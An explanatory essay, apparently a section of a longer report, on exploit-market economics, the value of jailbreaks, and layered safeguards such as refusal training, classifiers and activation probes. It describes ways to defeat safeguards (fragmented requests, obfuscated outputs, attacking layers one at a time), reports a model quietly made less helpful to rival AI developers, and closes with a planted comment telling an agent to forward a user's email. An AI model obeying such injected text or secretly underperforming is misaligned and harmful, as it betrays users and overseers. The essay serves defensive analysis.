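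Exploit prices suggest that buyers think about *n* in much this way. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* reports that buyers on criminal forums typically offered about $2,000 for an exploit of a patched flaw and more than $10,000 for an exploit of an unpatched one. A patch therefore removed about four-fifths of the price. The rest presumably remained because many people keep running old versions. Exploits of patched flaws stay on sale for months or even years.

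### Published prices for Chrome exploits

Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who find them, then resell them, mostly to governments and their contractors. Zerodium was the first to publish a full price chart, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which compares several brokers' public price lists from early 2026. SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Publishes Prices for Zero-Day Exploits* covers Zerodium's 2015 offers, and 9to5Mac reported that Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for Chrome exploits in 2024.

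| Broker and year | What the seller had to supply | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, 2015 | Code execution in Chrome | $30,000 |
| Zerodium, 2015 | The same, plus a sandbox escape | $80,000 |
| Zerodium, 2019 | Full exploit chain for Chrome | $500,000 |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Full exploit chain for Chrome on a desktop computer | $1,500,000 |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Full exploit chain for Chrome on a phone | $3,000,000 |

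Zerodium's $80,000 offer in 2015 and Crowdfense's $3 million offer in 2024 were for different goods, so they don't show that Chrome became 37 times harder to attack. Zerodium's offer covered only code execution and a sandbox escape. Crowdfense's was for phones, and TrendAI's breakdown shows that the seller also had to supply an exploit that gains higher privileges in the operating system.

It is safer to compare offers from the same broker. Zerodium's top price for Chrome rose about sixfold between 2015 and 2019, although the two prices may not be for exactly the same kind of exploit. Crowdfense may not have raised its price for desktop Chrome at all, since *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists its 2019 offer for Chrome on Windows at the same $1.5 million.

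Prices also depend on how many buyers want access to the target. Crowdfense offered $300,000 for a Firefox exploit chain, a fifth of its price for desktop Chrome. Firefox has far fewer users, so an exploit reaches fewer of the people a client might want to spy on. The price gap therefore doesn't show that Firefox is five times easier to attack.

The 2015 list is more informative about the sandbox, because one broker priced similar goods on the same day. Zerodium offered $30,000 for code execution in Chrome, Internet Explorer, Edge, Firefox or Safari. With a sandbox escape included, it offered $80,000 for Chrome and $50,000 for Internet Explorer, Edge or Safari. All of Chrome's extra price was therefore for escaping its sandbox. These prices are one broker's opinion, but Zerodium had a commercial reason to get them roughly right.

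### Offers and actual sales

A broker's price list shows the most it says it will pay for the best version of an exploit. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* makes clear that Crowdfense's widely reported $30 million was also a total on offer, not money it had paid. Actual sales rarely become public.

Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components from his employer between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his contracts at up to $4 million and his receipts at $1.3 million. For eight components, that averages up to $500,000 promised and about $160,000 received for each. The broker, Operation Zero, had publicly offered up to $20 million for tools to hack phones. *Confirmed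 Historical Prices* calls the 124-fold gap between that offer and what Williams received per component the most important figure in the market.

The comparison is poor because the $20 million was for everything needed to take over a phone, while Williams sold components, and much of what the broker owed him depended on later events. *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, in the newsletter Zero Day, reports that one of his contracts was for $2 million, which court documents describe as consistent with a public offer by the same broker. Public offers can apparently be genuine if the seller has what the broker wants.

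Under the contracts, both Williams and the broker would have lost money from a quick patch. Operation Zero generally paid part of the price once it had confirmed that the code worked, and the rest only if the code kept working. For one tool, it agreed to pay a lump sum of $300,000 and two further instalments of $100,000. For another, it agreed to pay $10,000 a month for at least three months of support.

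The finder of an exploit can also receive much less than the final user pays. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which draws on interviews with about thirty people from the trade and government, reports that an exploit may pass through several middlemen, with extremely high mark-ups by the time a government buys it. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a 2026 study of these middlemen, also finds that they raise prices. According to Ellis, two former brokers have disclosed commissions of about 15–17%. These seem modest by comparison, though several in a row would add up.

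The labour involved gives a rough check on these prices. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that a zero-day exploit for a widely used product can take between six and eighteen months of full-time work. At an assumed $300,000 a year for a skilled engineer and equipment, that is $150,000 to $450,000 per exploit, and a modern target often requires a chain of several. Some of that work earns nothing, because the product's maker may patch the flaw before the seller has finished testing the exploit. It is therefore plausible that a complete Chrome chain costs about as much to make as the $1.5 million offered for one.

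### The fall in iPhone prices

In September 2019 Zerodium cut its top offer for a one-click iPhone exploit, which needs the victim to tap something, from $1.5 million to $1 million. It also offered more for an Android exploit that needed no click ($2.5 million) than for the iPhone equivalent ($2 million). Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said that researchers had flooded the market with iPhone exploits and that his company was starting to refuse some, according to 9to5Mac's *Exploit market 'flooded' with iOS vulnerabilities, driving down their value*. As a buyer, Bekrar had an interest in lower prices. But a director of Zerodium's competitor Crowdfense agreed that more iPhone exploit chains were for sale, though not all were good enough for intelligence work.

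There was a similar glut before the release of iOS 14. Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two to three months, as SecurityWeek's *Increased Focus on iOS Hacking Leads to Drop in Exploit Prices* reports. Its prices for zero-click exploits did not change, because only a few appeared each year. Zuk Avraham, the founder of two security companies, said the surplus also arose because researchers expected Apple's next processor to include a protection against memory errors and were selling their exploits while they still could.

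So high prices had attracted more researchers, who found more exploits and brought some of the prices down. This could have happened without Apple's phones becoming less secure. Anyone who uses exploit prices to measure security has to account for the number of people searching, which depends partly on the prices. A fall in price, whatever the reason, still hurts the defender because it lowers *F* for the next attacker.

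### Whether the market led to containment

The dates do not fit well with the idea that rising exploit prices alerted browser makers to the danger and pushed them towards containment. Chromium had its sandbox in 2008, seven years before Zerodium published its price list. Reis and colleagues spent five years on site isolation before its launch in 2018, so they must also have started before the list appeared.

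A private market for exploits existed before the sandbox. *Confirmed Historical Prices* includes a $50,000 sale of a Linux exploit to a US government agency, which the seller, Charlie Miller, described in a 2007 paper. Google's engineers may well have known about such sales, but Barth and colleagues priced only the attacker's website and visitors. They assumed that the attacker had a working exploit, so they didn't need to know what it cost.

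By 2012, press reports put the price of a Chrome exploit at between $80,000 and $200,000, according to the same compilation. The Chromium Blog (2012) announced that Google would pay $60,000 for a full exploit in order to learn from it. Containment was already in place, and Zerodium later offered $50,000 for an escape from Chrome's sandbox, which suggests that containment was more a cause of higher attack prices than a response to them. A model developer who waits for a market price before investing in containment would be less cautious than the browser makers were.

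### Whether jailbreaks have a market

The broker lists that TrendAI compiled cover phones, browsers, office programs, servers, routers and firewalls, but not jailbreaks. This is only weak evidence that nobody sells jailbreaks, because criminals don't publish price lists where governments can read them. People could sell jailbreaks on forums, resell access to accounts on which a jailbreak works, or charge a subscription for a chatbot that passes requests to a jailbroken model.

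The criminal trade in ordinary exploits gives some idea of what such a market might look like. For *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation*, Allodi (2017) joined a Russian forum under a false identity and studied seven years of its records. A single exploit cost $2,000 on average and $8,000 at most, and nearly all were for flaws already public. Other sellers rented out exploit kits for $150 to $2,000 per rental of two to three weeks, and kept the kits up to date themselves. Renting spreads *F* over many customers. Allodi also found that attackers were more likely to use the exploits in cheaper packages.

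A subscription to a jailbroken model would work much the same way. The seller would keep finding new jailbreaks as the developer blocked old ones, and customers would not need to know how they worked. Such a seller is a persistent attacker with paid staff, and closing one customer's account would hardly affect the business.

Forum prices should be treated with some caution even where they exist. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found an average asking price of around $100,000 for code-execution exploits in just over 20 listings, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. Kaspersky's analyst warned that some offers may be fake and that many sales happen in private. A buyer can at least test an exploit on a spare computer, but someone who buys a jailbreak for help in a field they don't understand may be unable to tell whether the answers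 are good.

Several things probably keep the price of a jailbreak down. People publish jailbreaks for free, as the blog lists cited by Williams-King and colleagues show, and few buyers will pay much for something they can copy. A developer who fixes a hosted model also fixes it for every user at once, so the seller loses the later sales that Trend Micro found for exploits of patched software. A jailbreak keeps some value if it works on other models or if the developer is slow to fix it. The phrase that Williams-King and colleagues found circulating for 22 months would have given a fraudster plenty of time to recover $500.

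### Worse answers from jailbroken models

A jailbreak may also make the model's answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attacker gets past its refusals. Judging a bomb recipe takes an expert, and outsiders usually lack a version of the model without safeguards to compare it with. So they used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and made models refuse them. They instructed or retrained Meta's Llama models to refuse a harmless subject. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to seem to be about bombs or drug trafficking and relied on the model's existing refusals.

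They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The tax is measured only on answers that got past the refusal, which keeps it separate from the success rate. In the break-even condition, the success rate is *p*, and the tax reduces *v*.

"The Jailbreak Tax" reports that eight kinds of jailbreak differed widely in how much they reduced a model's accuracy. The worst reduced a Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics by as much as 92%. Others barely reduced accuracy, including one that filled the model's input with example dialogues, though in one test it got past refusals on fewer than a fifth of biology questions. A jailbreak's success rate had no clear relation to the loss of accuracy, and the loss was not smaller for larger models or greater for harder questions. On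 Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the methods succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any method was 26%.

An attacker cares about *p* and *v* together. An attack that almost always succeeds but lowers accuracy by 26% still delivers about 73% of what the model could do without refusals, far more than an attack that gets perfect answers to one request in five. In the login-page example, if value falls in proportion to accuracy, a 26% drop reduces a page's value from $6 to $4.44 and raises the break-even point from 200 requests to 291. A 92% drop reduces the value to 48 cents, and the fraudster loses money on every request.

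Developers should not count on the tax as a safeguard. The tests used older models and mostly covered mathematics, and a sensible attacker will choose one of the methods that reduce accuracy less. Nikolić and colleagues also retrained some of the Llama models to undo the refusals, which largely preserved their accuracy, and anyone can do the same to an open-weight model.

### The cheapest adequate model

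Open-weight models are probably the most important limit on what a jailbreak is worth, because nobody will pay more for a jailbroken answer than its added value over the best answer they can get elsewhere.

Suppose an open-weight model costs almost nothing to run and writes a login page worth $5. The jailbroken page, at $6, is worth only $1 more. Half of the fraudster's requests succeed, so each request brings in an average of 50 cents of extra value and costs 50 cents, and the fraudster never recovers the $500. With a 26% tax, the jailbroken page is worth less than the open-weight model's page, so the fraudster has no reason to jailbreak the hosted model.

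How long a jailbreak of a closed model gives an attacker an advantage depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026) found a larger gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If a closed model first becomes good enough for a task in June, an attacker can expect an open-weight model to match it by about September on the first estimate, or around the new year on the second.

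Both estimates are averages over many tests, and the lag for a particular harmful task could be shorter or longer. In tests of hacking ability by the security company Forescout, the two most capable models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K2.5. Forescout did not need complex prompts with either.

Once an open-weight model is good enough for a task, better safeguards on a hosted model can no longer make that task much more expensive for attackers. Safeguards help most with abilities that only the newest closed models have, where they delay attackers by some months. That delay can still be valuable if people use it to fix software or prepare other defences. Because open-weight models later catch up, a jailbreak is worth most just after a developer releases a more capable model.

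Attackers also have substitutes for exploits. Ellis argues that a ransomware gang buys access and does not care whether it comes from a zero-day, an old flaw or a stolen password.

An attacker who wants to hijack a stranger's AI assistant to read their email cannot use an open-weight model instead, because the value lies in what that assistant can access. A prompt injection that worked reliably on a popular agent would resemble a browser exploit much more than a jailbreak does, because the attacker could use the same method on many victims and steal something valuable from each. Phishing might still be cheaper, but on economic grounds a serious market seems more likely to develop for prompt injections than for jailbreaks.

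### How models raise the profit from ordinary exploits

Carlini and colleagues examined what a jailbroken or open-weight model is worth to criminals who already break into computers for money. These attackers have usually had to choose between studying a few valuable victims closely and treating very many victims alike. Ransomware takes the second approach by encrypting every victim's files and demanding payment. Attackers do this because searching each computer for the most damaging secret would take too much human time, but language models can do that search.

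The researchers tried several such attacks on old public data, their own files and test systems:

- They searched half a million emails from the bankrupt company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool found just over 300, and fewer than 70% of the items it flagged were real. A language model found more than 600 with over 95% precision. It cost $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the conventional tool, which would pay if a password were worth more than 40 cents.
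- Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the employees' emails and correctly identified one who was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars.
- A model that controlled a logged-in banking page worked through 11 clicks and 7 text entries to set up a $500 transfer, for about $3. The real bank would have asked the customer for a second confirmation.
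- Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined 200 little-used Chrome extensions for $270 and reported flaws in 54. The researchers confirmed 19, of which three were severe.

The first three raise *v* by getting more out of a computer that the attacker already controls. The extension experiment lowers *F*. Finding each severe flaw cost $90, not counting the time people spent checking the reports. If an extension has 1,000 users, the attacker needs only 9 cents from each to recover that. Carlini and colleagues still thought the attack was unlikely to be profitable in 2025, because companies with millions of users offered an average of only $501 for the same type of flaw. They expected falling AI prices to change this, and noted that GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price.

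A model's errors matter less to these attackers than to most users of AI. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker's income falls by only about 10%.

Safeguards barely slowed the researchers down. In another test, they had a model transcribe 83,741 scanned pages and pick out personal data, which required a simple jailbreak. The jailbreak failed on 1,067 pages, or about 1.3%, and they didn't bother to look for a better one. Reading documents is an ordinary task, so a developer can't easily block criminals from using a model for it without blocking other users too.

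Their assumption that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software is out of date. By 2026, half of the models that Forescout tested could write working exploits unaided, and Google was crediting AI systems with finding some of the flaws it fixed in Chrome. This lowers *F* for attackers in well-defended software too, but it may also lower *n*. IT Brief New Zealand argues that a secret flaw stays useful for less time when other people's AI systems are likely to find it, which encourages attackers to use it sooner. Whether attackers gain overall then depends on how quickly software makers turn the discoveries into patches that users install.

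### Attackers who do not need a profit

Carlini and colleagues deliberately set aside attackers with other motives, such as spies and ideologues. A break-even point means little to such people, because they are willing to lose money. What limits them is a budget. Someone who needs a single success can expect to make 1 ÷ *p* attempts, so the attack is affordable when

*F* + *c* ÷ *p* ≤ *B*

where *B* is the budget. The value of a success no longer appears. Nor does *n*, as long as the flaw stays open long enough for the few attempts required.

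In the browser example, one phone would cost such an attacker about $3,005,000. No business would spend that to earn a single $65,000 fee, but a government might spend it to read one opponent's messages. Many governments pay less by buying from a company that spreads the cost over its clients. Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* attributes 13 of the 17 known zero-days in Google products and Android devices that year to commercial surveillance vendors. Unlike their clients, these companies have to make a profit, so measures that shorten an exploit's life can still hurt the clients indirectly.

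Higher prices also force a government to ration. The US National Security Agency had $25.1 million for covert purchases of vulnerabilities in 2013, according to leaked budget documents in *Confirmed Historical Prices*. That would have bought about 125 Chrome exploits at the highest price reported in the press in 2012, but only eight exploits at Crowdfense's top offer in 2024. The exploits are not the same, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of price. Even well-equipped state attackers rely mainly on flaws that are already known, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*.

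The same calculation is much more worrying for a jailbreak. With the figures in the login-page example, one successful answer costs an expected $501. If a jailbreak for weapons questions were as cheap, a terrorist could easily afford it, and fixing it after 100 uses would not stop someone who needed only ten. Inaccurate answers would be more of an obstacle. If a project needed ten correct answers in a row, and a jailbreak reduced the chance of each being correct from 100% to 74%, all ten would be right only about 5% of the time. An attacker who could check the answers elsewhere would do better. Against such an attacker, a developer has to make the first few successes cost more than the attacker can spend, by making jailbreaks hard to find and unlikely to work on any one attempt.

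## Layering safeguards on a model that answers questions

Once a jailbroken model has explained how to make a weapon, the developer cannot take the explanation back. Safeguards against misuse therefore have to work before the user reads the answer, and no single safeguard does this reliably. Developers with the strongest defences train the model to refuse, screen the request, monitor the model while it works and screen the answer. Security engineers call this approach defence in depth.

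### What each layer examines

Refusal training, also called safety fine-tuning, changes the model itself, so the model can draw on the whole conversation when it decides whether to refuse, and no second model is needed. It adds almost no cost or delay to an answer, but it is weak on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of a large set of jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions.

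Models that reason at length before answering are generally harder to jailbreak, according to *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research group FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). But users wait longer for answers, and the extra text costs money to generate. Refusal training is also awkward to adjust. If a model refuses too many questions from chemistry students, the developer has to retrain it, whereas a classifier can be adjusted by changing its threshold.

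An input classifier checks each request before the model answers. It can stop an obvious attack before the model uses any compute on a reply, but it has to classify the request without access to the answer. Attackers exploit this by disguising harmful requests, and the classifier may also block legitimate questions from toxicologists and nurses.

The third layer monitors the model while it writes. Each time a model adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe is a formula that turns those numbers into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

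*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights learned in training. The formula multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed *a*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

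A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, so Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average afterwards. Some harmful answers begin harmlessly, and because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, training could teach the probe to flag harmless openings. The researchers therefore give the most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score is highest. The probe caught nearly as many jailbreaks as a separate classifier built on a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

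Developers can also monitor the reasoning that many models write before answering, which users normally don't see. Timm and colleagues recommend this because a harmful plan may be readable in the reasoning even when the answer is encoded. A second model has to read all that text, so this presumably takes far more compute than a probe.

The last layer, the output classifier, checks the answer. Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, and holding it back until it was complete would cause a noticeable delay. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output classifier to estimate, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. The user keeps the text already shown, and a harmless answer that sets off the classifier halfway through stays unfinished. This layer also depends on the code that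 connects the classifier to the rest of the system. In one test, an error in that code let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call their method Constitutional Classifiers because it starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the chemical-weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. Other software translates and rewords the examples and adds known styles of jailbreak. The researchers then train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. Without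 the permitted list, the classifiers refuse far too much. If a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the rules and generate new examples.

Of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype of the safeguarded model, about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. Nine described one that got more than six answered. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading more than the safeguards, for instance with very long answers that gained marks because of their length.

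Sharma and colleagues then took a random tenth of the testers' prompts and measured how often they succeeded with different sets of safeguards.

| Safeguards in place | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because the testers had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers that even a model without safeguards rarely gave a useful answer. Adding the input classifier cut successes to a seventh, and adding the output classifier cut the remaining successes to a quarter.

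However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. The researchers built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, many more permitted categories and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks unlike those in its training data from 86% to 4.4% on chemical-weapons questions. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computing required by 23.7%.

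The thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and the 0.38% come from different systems, though people often quote them together. Human testers never specifically attacked the practical version. The 0.38% also covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons from the human test, refusals rose to about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic has since reported that a bounty programme on the first generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

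### What broke, and the second generation

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, kept attacking the paired classifiers and found two kinds of weakness. In a *reconstruction attack*, the request arrives in fragments that look harmless until the model puts them together. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the model disguises its answer, sometimes in a way that makes sense only to a reader who has also seen the request. Both attacks exploit the fact that one classifier reads only the request and the other reads only the answer.

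They therefore replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to beat but needed 50% more computing than the pair. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. Finally they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe. The finished system works in three steps:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
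2. If the score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The system adds the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the total is too high.

Testers tried each of the four designs with eight weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards.

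| Design | Added computing (pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

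Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of testing the final design, and it took 30 hours to find. No jailbreak got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail or more. Anthropic estimates that the design adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run one of its large models.

The clearest improvement is the fall in cost. The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests because the counts are so small. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the pair's rate, they would have found three or four, so the difference could be luck. The evidence is firmer for the three newer designs combined, with eight in 993,000 queries compared with about 19 expected at the pair's rate. Reading both sides of the exchange seems to help, but the table doesn't establish which of the three newer designs is the most robust.

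The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% reduction from the original 0.38%. Compared with the pair's rate of 0.073% in the table, the reduction is about a third. Both intermediate designs refuse less than the final one.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final design's record comes from the same kind of programme, so it is weaker evidence of how well the design would withstand such experts.

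### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that three layers each let through 10% of attempts. The protection they give together depends almost entirely on how their failures are related.

If three layers each let through 10% of attempts and fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts get past all three, and an attacker needs about 1,000 tries on average. If the attacker can defeat each layer separately, each takes about ten tries, or 30 in all. If the same trick defeats all three, about ten tries are enough and the extra layers add nothing. For *k* layers that each let through a share *p* of attempts, the expected numbers of tries in these three cases are (1/*p*)^*k*, *k*/*p* and 1/*p*.

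| Layers, each letting through 10% | Independent failures | Each layer defeated separately | One trick defeats all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 50 | 10 |

ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing from a US policy group, puts attackers' success rate in the five-layer case at 0.001%. That result depends entirely on the assumption that the layers fail independently, which the briefing mentions only in passing. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate against a test pipeline from 0% to 71% by defeating its layers one at a time, and still reached 33% with an attack developed without access to that pipeline.

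A developer who wants to stay near the left-hand column should choose layers that fail for different reasons. Three classifiers built from the same model on the same examples will probably share many blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of safeguards on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did, and used less compute. But the researchers had trained all of these on similar data, so a kind of attack missing from that data might still get past every layer.

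The developer should also avoid revealing which layer blocked an attempt, because an attacker who knows can work on one layer at a time. Identical refusal messages help. So does merging scores before the decision, as in the final Anthropic design, since the attacker can't tell whether the probe or the classifier led to the refusal. Showing answers as the model writes them gives some of this information away, because an answer that stops halfway must have passed the input check. Holding the text back would hide this, but every user would have to wait.

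Secrecy also hurts honest users, who can't rephrase a request or appeal if they don't know what went wrong. Anthropic went further in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, then its newest public model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the model's system card (the developer's report on its abilities, risks and safeguards) about making the model less effective at helping to develop rival AI systems. Users would not have known when this was happening. Anthropic later reversed the policy.

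The arithmetic applies only when every layer checks every attempt. In a cascade, the second stage never examines an attack that the first stage misses. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives. Then 2% + (98% × 10%) = 11.8% get through, which is slightly worse than using the second stage alone. Two independent layers with the same error rates would let through 0.2%. A cascade saves money, but its first stage has to flag exchanges very readily to be safe. Anthropic's probe sends on about 110 exchanges for every one that the system finally refuses. Cunningham and colleagues compensated for the missed attacks by combining the two stages' scores, and on their test data the cascade stopped more attacks than the separate classifier did alone.

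### What developers deploy

Companies that host their own models usually add other layers to refusal training, although Timm and colleagues found that the results vary enormously between developers. OpenAI's 2025 design, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, is also a cascade. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intent, but screening by topic sends all biology content, including students' homework, to the second stage.

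Anthropic has been unusually open about how much harmless use it blocks. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the model's classifiers blocked almost all biology requests at launch and passed them to a less capable model. The company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* calls this approach a "safety margin". The company deliberately sets the classifiers to react to some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

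Anthropic has since narrowed the margin in some places. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The September system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes safeguards meant to block the same risky exchanges as before, except that Anthropic now allows some searching for vulnerabilities in source code.

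Anthropic has also added a classifier to stop the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier succeeds in more than 99% of cases. That figure is for one known technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier will stop new ones.

The Fable 5 launch shows why a refusal rate averaged over all traffic can mislead. A rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users, but if 1% of requests concern biology and all the refusals fall on them, the system refuses one biology request in 20. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their tests, where false positives rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general use. Developers therefore need to measure a safeguard's burden on the people who work in the field it covers.

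Passing a blocked request to a weaker model reduces that burden because the user still gets some answer. It also lets the developer set a wider safety margin.

### Knowledge cannot be kept from the model

Chromium's sandbox works because the user's files and passwords lie outside the renderer, and the browser kernel can block access to them. A language model has no such separation, because its information about chemistry is spread through the same billions of numbers it uses to write a poem or correct an essay. The developer can't put the dangerous part behind a boundary, so all four layers try to prevent a successful attack, and if they all fail, the attacker gets whatever information the model contains.

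The most direct substitute would be to remove the knowledge. *Machine unlearning* is further training meant to make a finished model forget particular material. If it worked completely, even a jailbroken model would have no dangerous knowledge to reveal, though an attacker could still make it repeat text they had supplied. According to ARI, current methods leave some of the dangerous knowledge behind, remain open to attack, and make the model worse at other things. The briefing gives no measurements, so it is hard to say how serious each problem is.

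Alternatively, the developer can leave dangerous documents out of the training data. This is more like keeping the passwords outside the renderer, and it should be harder to undo than unlearning. But as with the classifiers, much of what helps someone make a pathogen also helps someone make a vaccine, so a filter strict enough to remove the dangerous material would leave the model of little use to biologists. A capable model may also be able to work out missing steps from the science that remains, or find them if it can search the web. So filtering seems more promising for narrow, specialised recipes than for general skill in biology, and it will probably become less promising as models get better at reasoning.

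Some protection has also come from the "jailbreak tax", the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. Cunningham and colleagues used a set of very hard science questions to test two attacks of the kind that beat the paired classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. Such losses compound over a long series of answers. The most successful tester in the study by Sharma and colleagues got detailed answers to 60% of the questions, and at that rate an attacker would get ten in a row only about 0.6% of the time.

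Developers can't count on this for long. Nikolić and colleagues did not find a smaller loss in larger models, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable. A good universal jailbreak also removes the protection that comes from needing many answers, which is why both Anthropic papers focus on them.

The remaining possibility is to give the public a less capable version of the model. Anthropic instead uses the same underlying model for Fable, which it offers to everyone, and Mythos, which it offers only to approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable differs in having strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic chose the same arrangement for the first pair because of how capable the model was, according to the June system card (Anthropic, 2026). An attacker who got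 past all of Fable's safeguards would therefore have much the same abilities available as an approved user of Mythos.

Sending risky requests to a weaker model is closer to sandboxing, because the weaker model lacks some of the ability, so even a successful jailbreak yields less. But a sandbox confines every page, including those nobody suspects, while the weaker model receives only the requests a classifier flags. Fable 5 at launch came nearest to the browser design, since it diverted almost all biology requests and so depended little on judging who meant harm. Anthropic kept that arrangement for about two months before letting most of the blocked requests through again.

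## Limiting what a hijacked AI agent can do

Suppose a user asks the AI agent in their browser to buy the ingredients for a lasagne. The agent looks up a recipe, opens a grocery shop where the user has an account, fills the basket and pays. The user is also logged in to their email. An attacker has posted a comment under the recipe with instructions for any AI agent that reads it to open the user's inbox and send the messages to the attacker.

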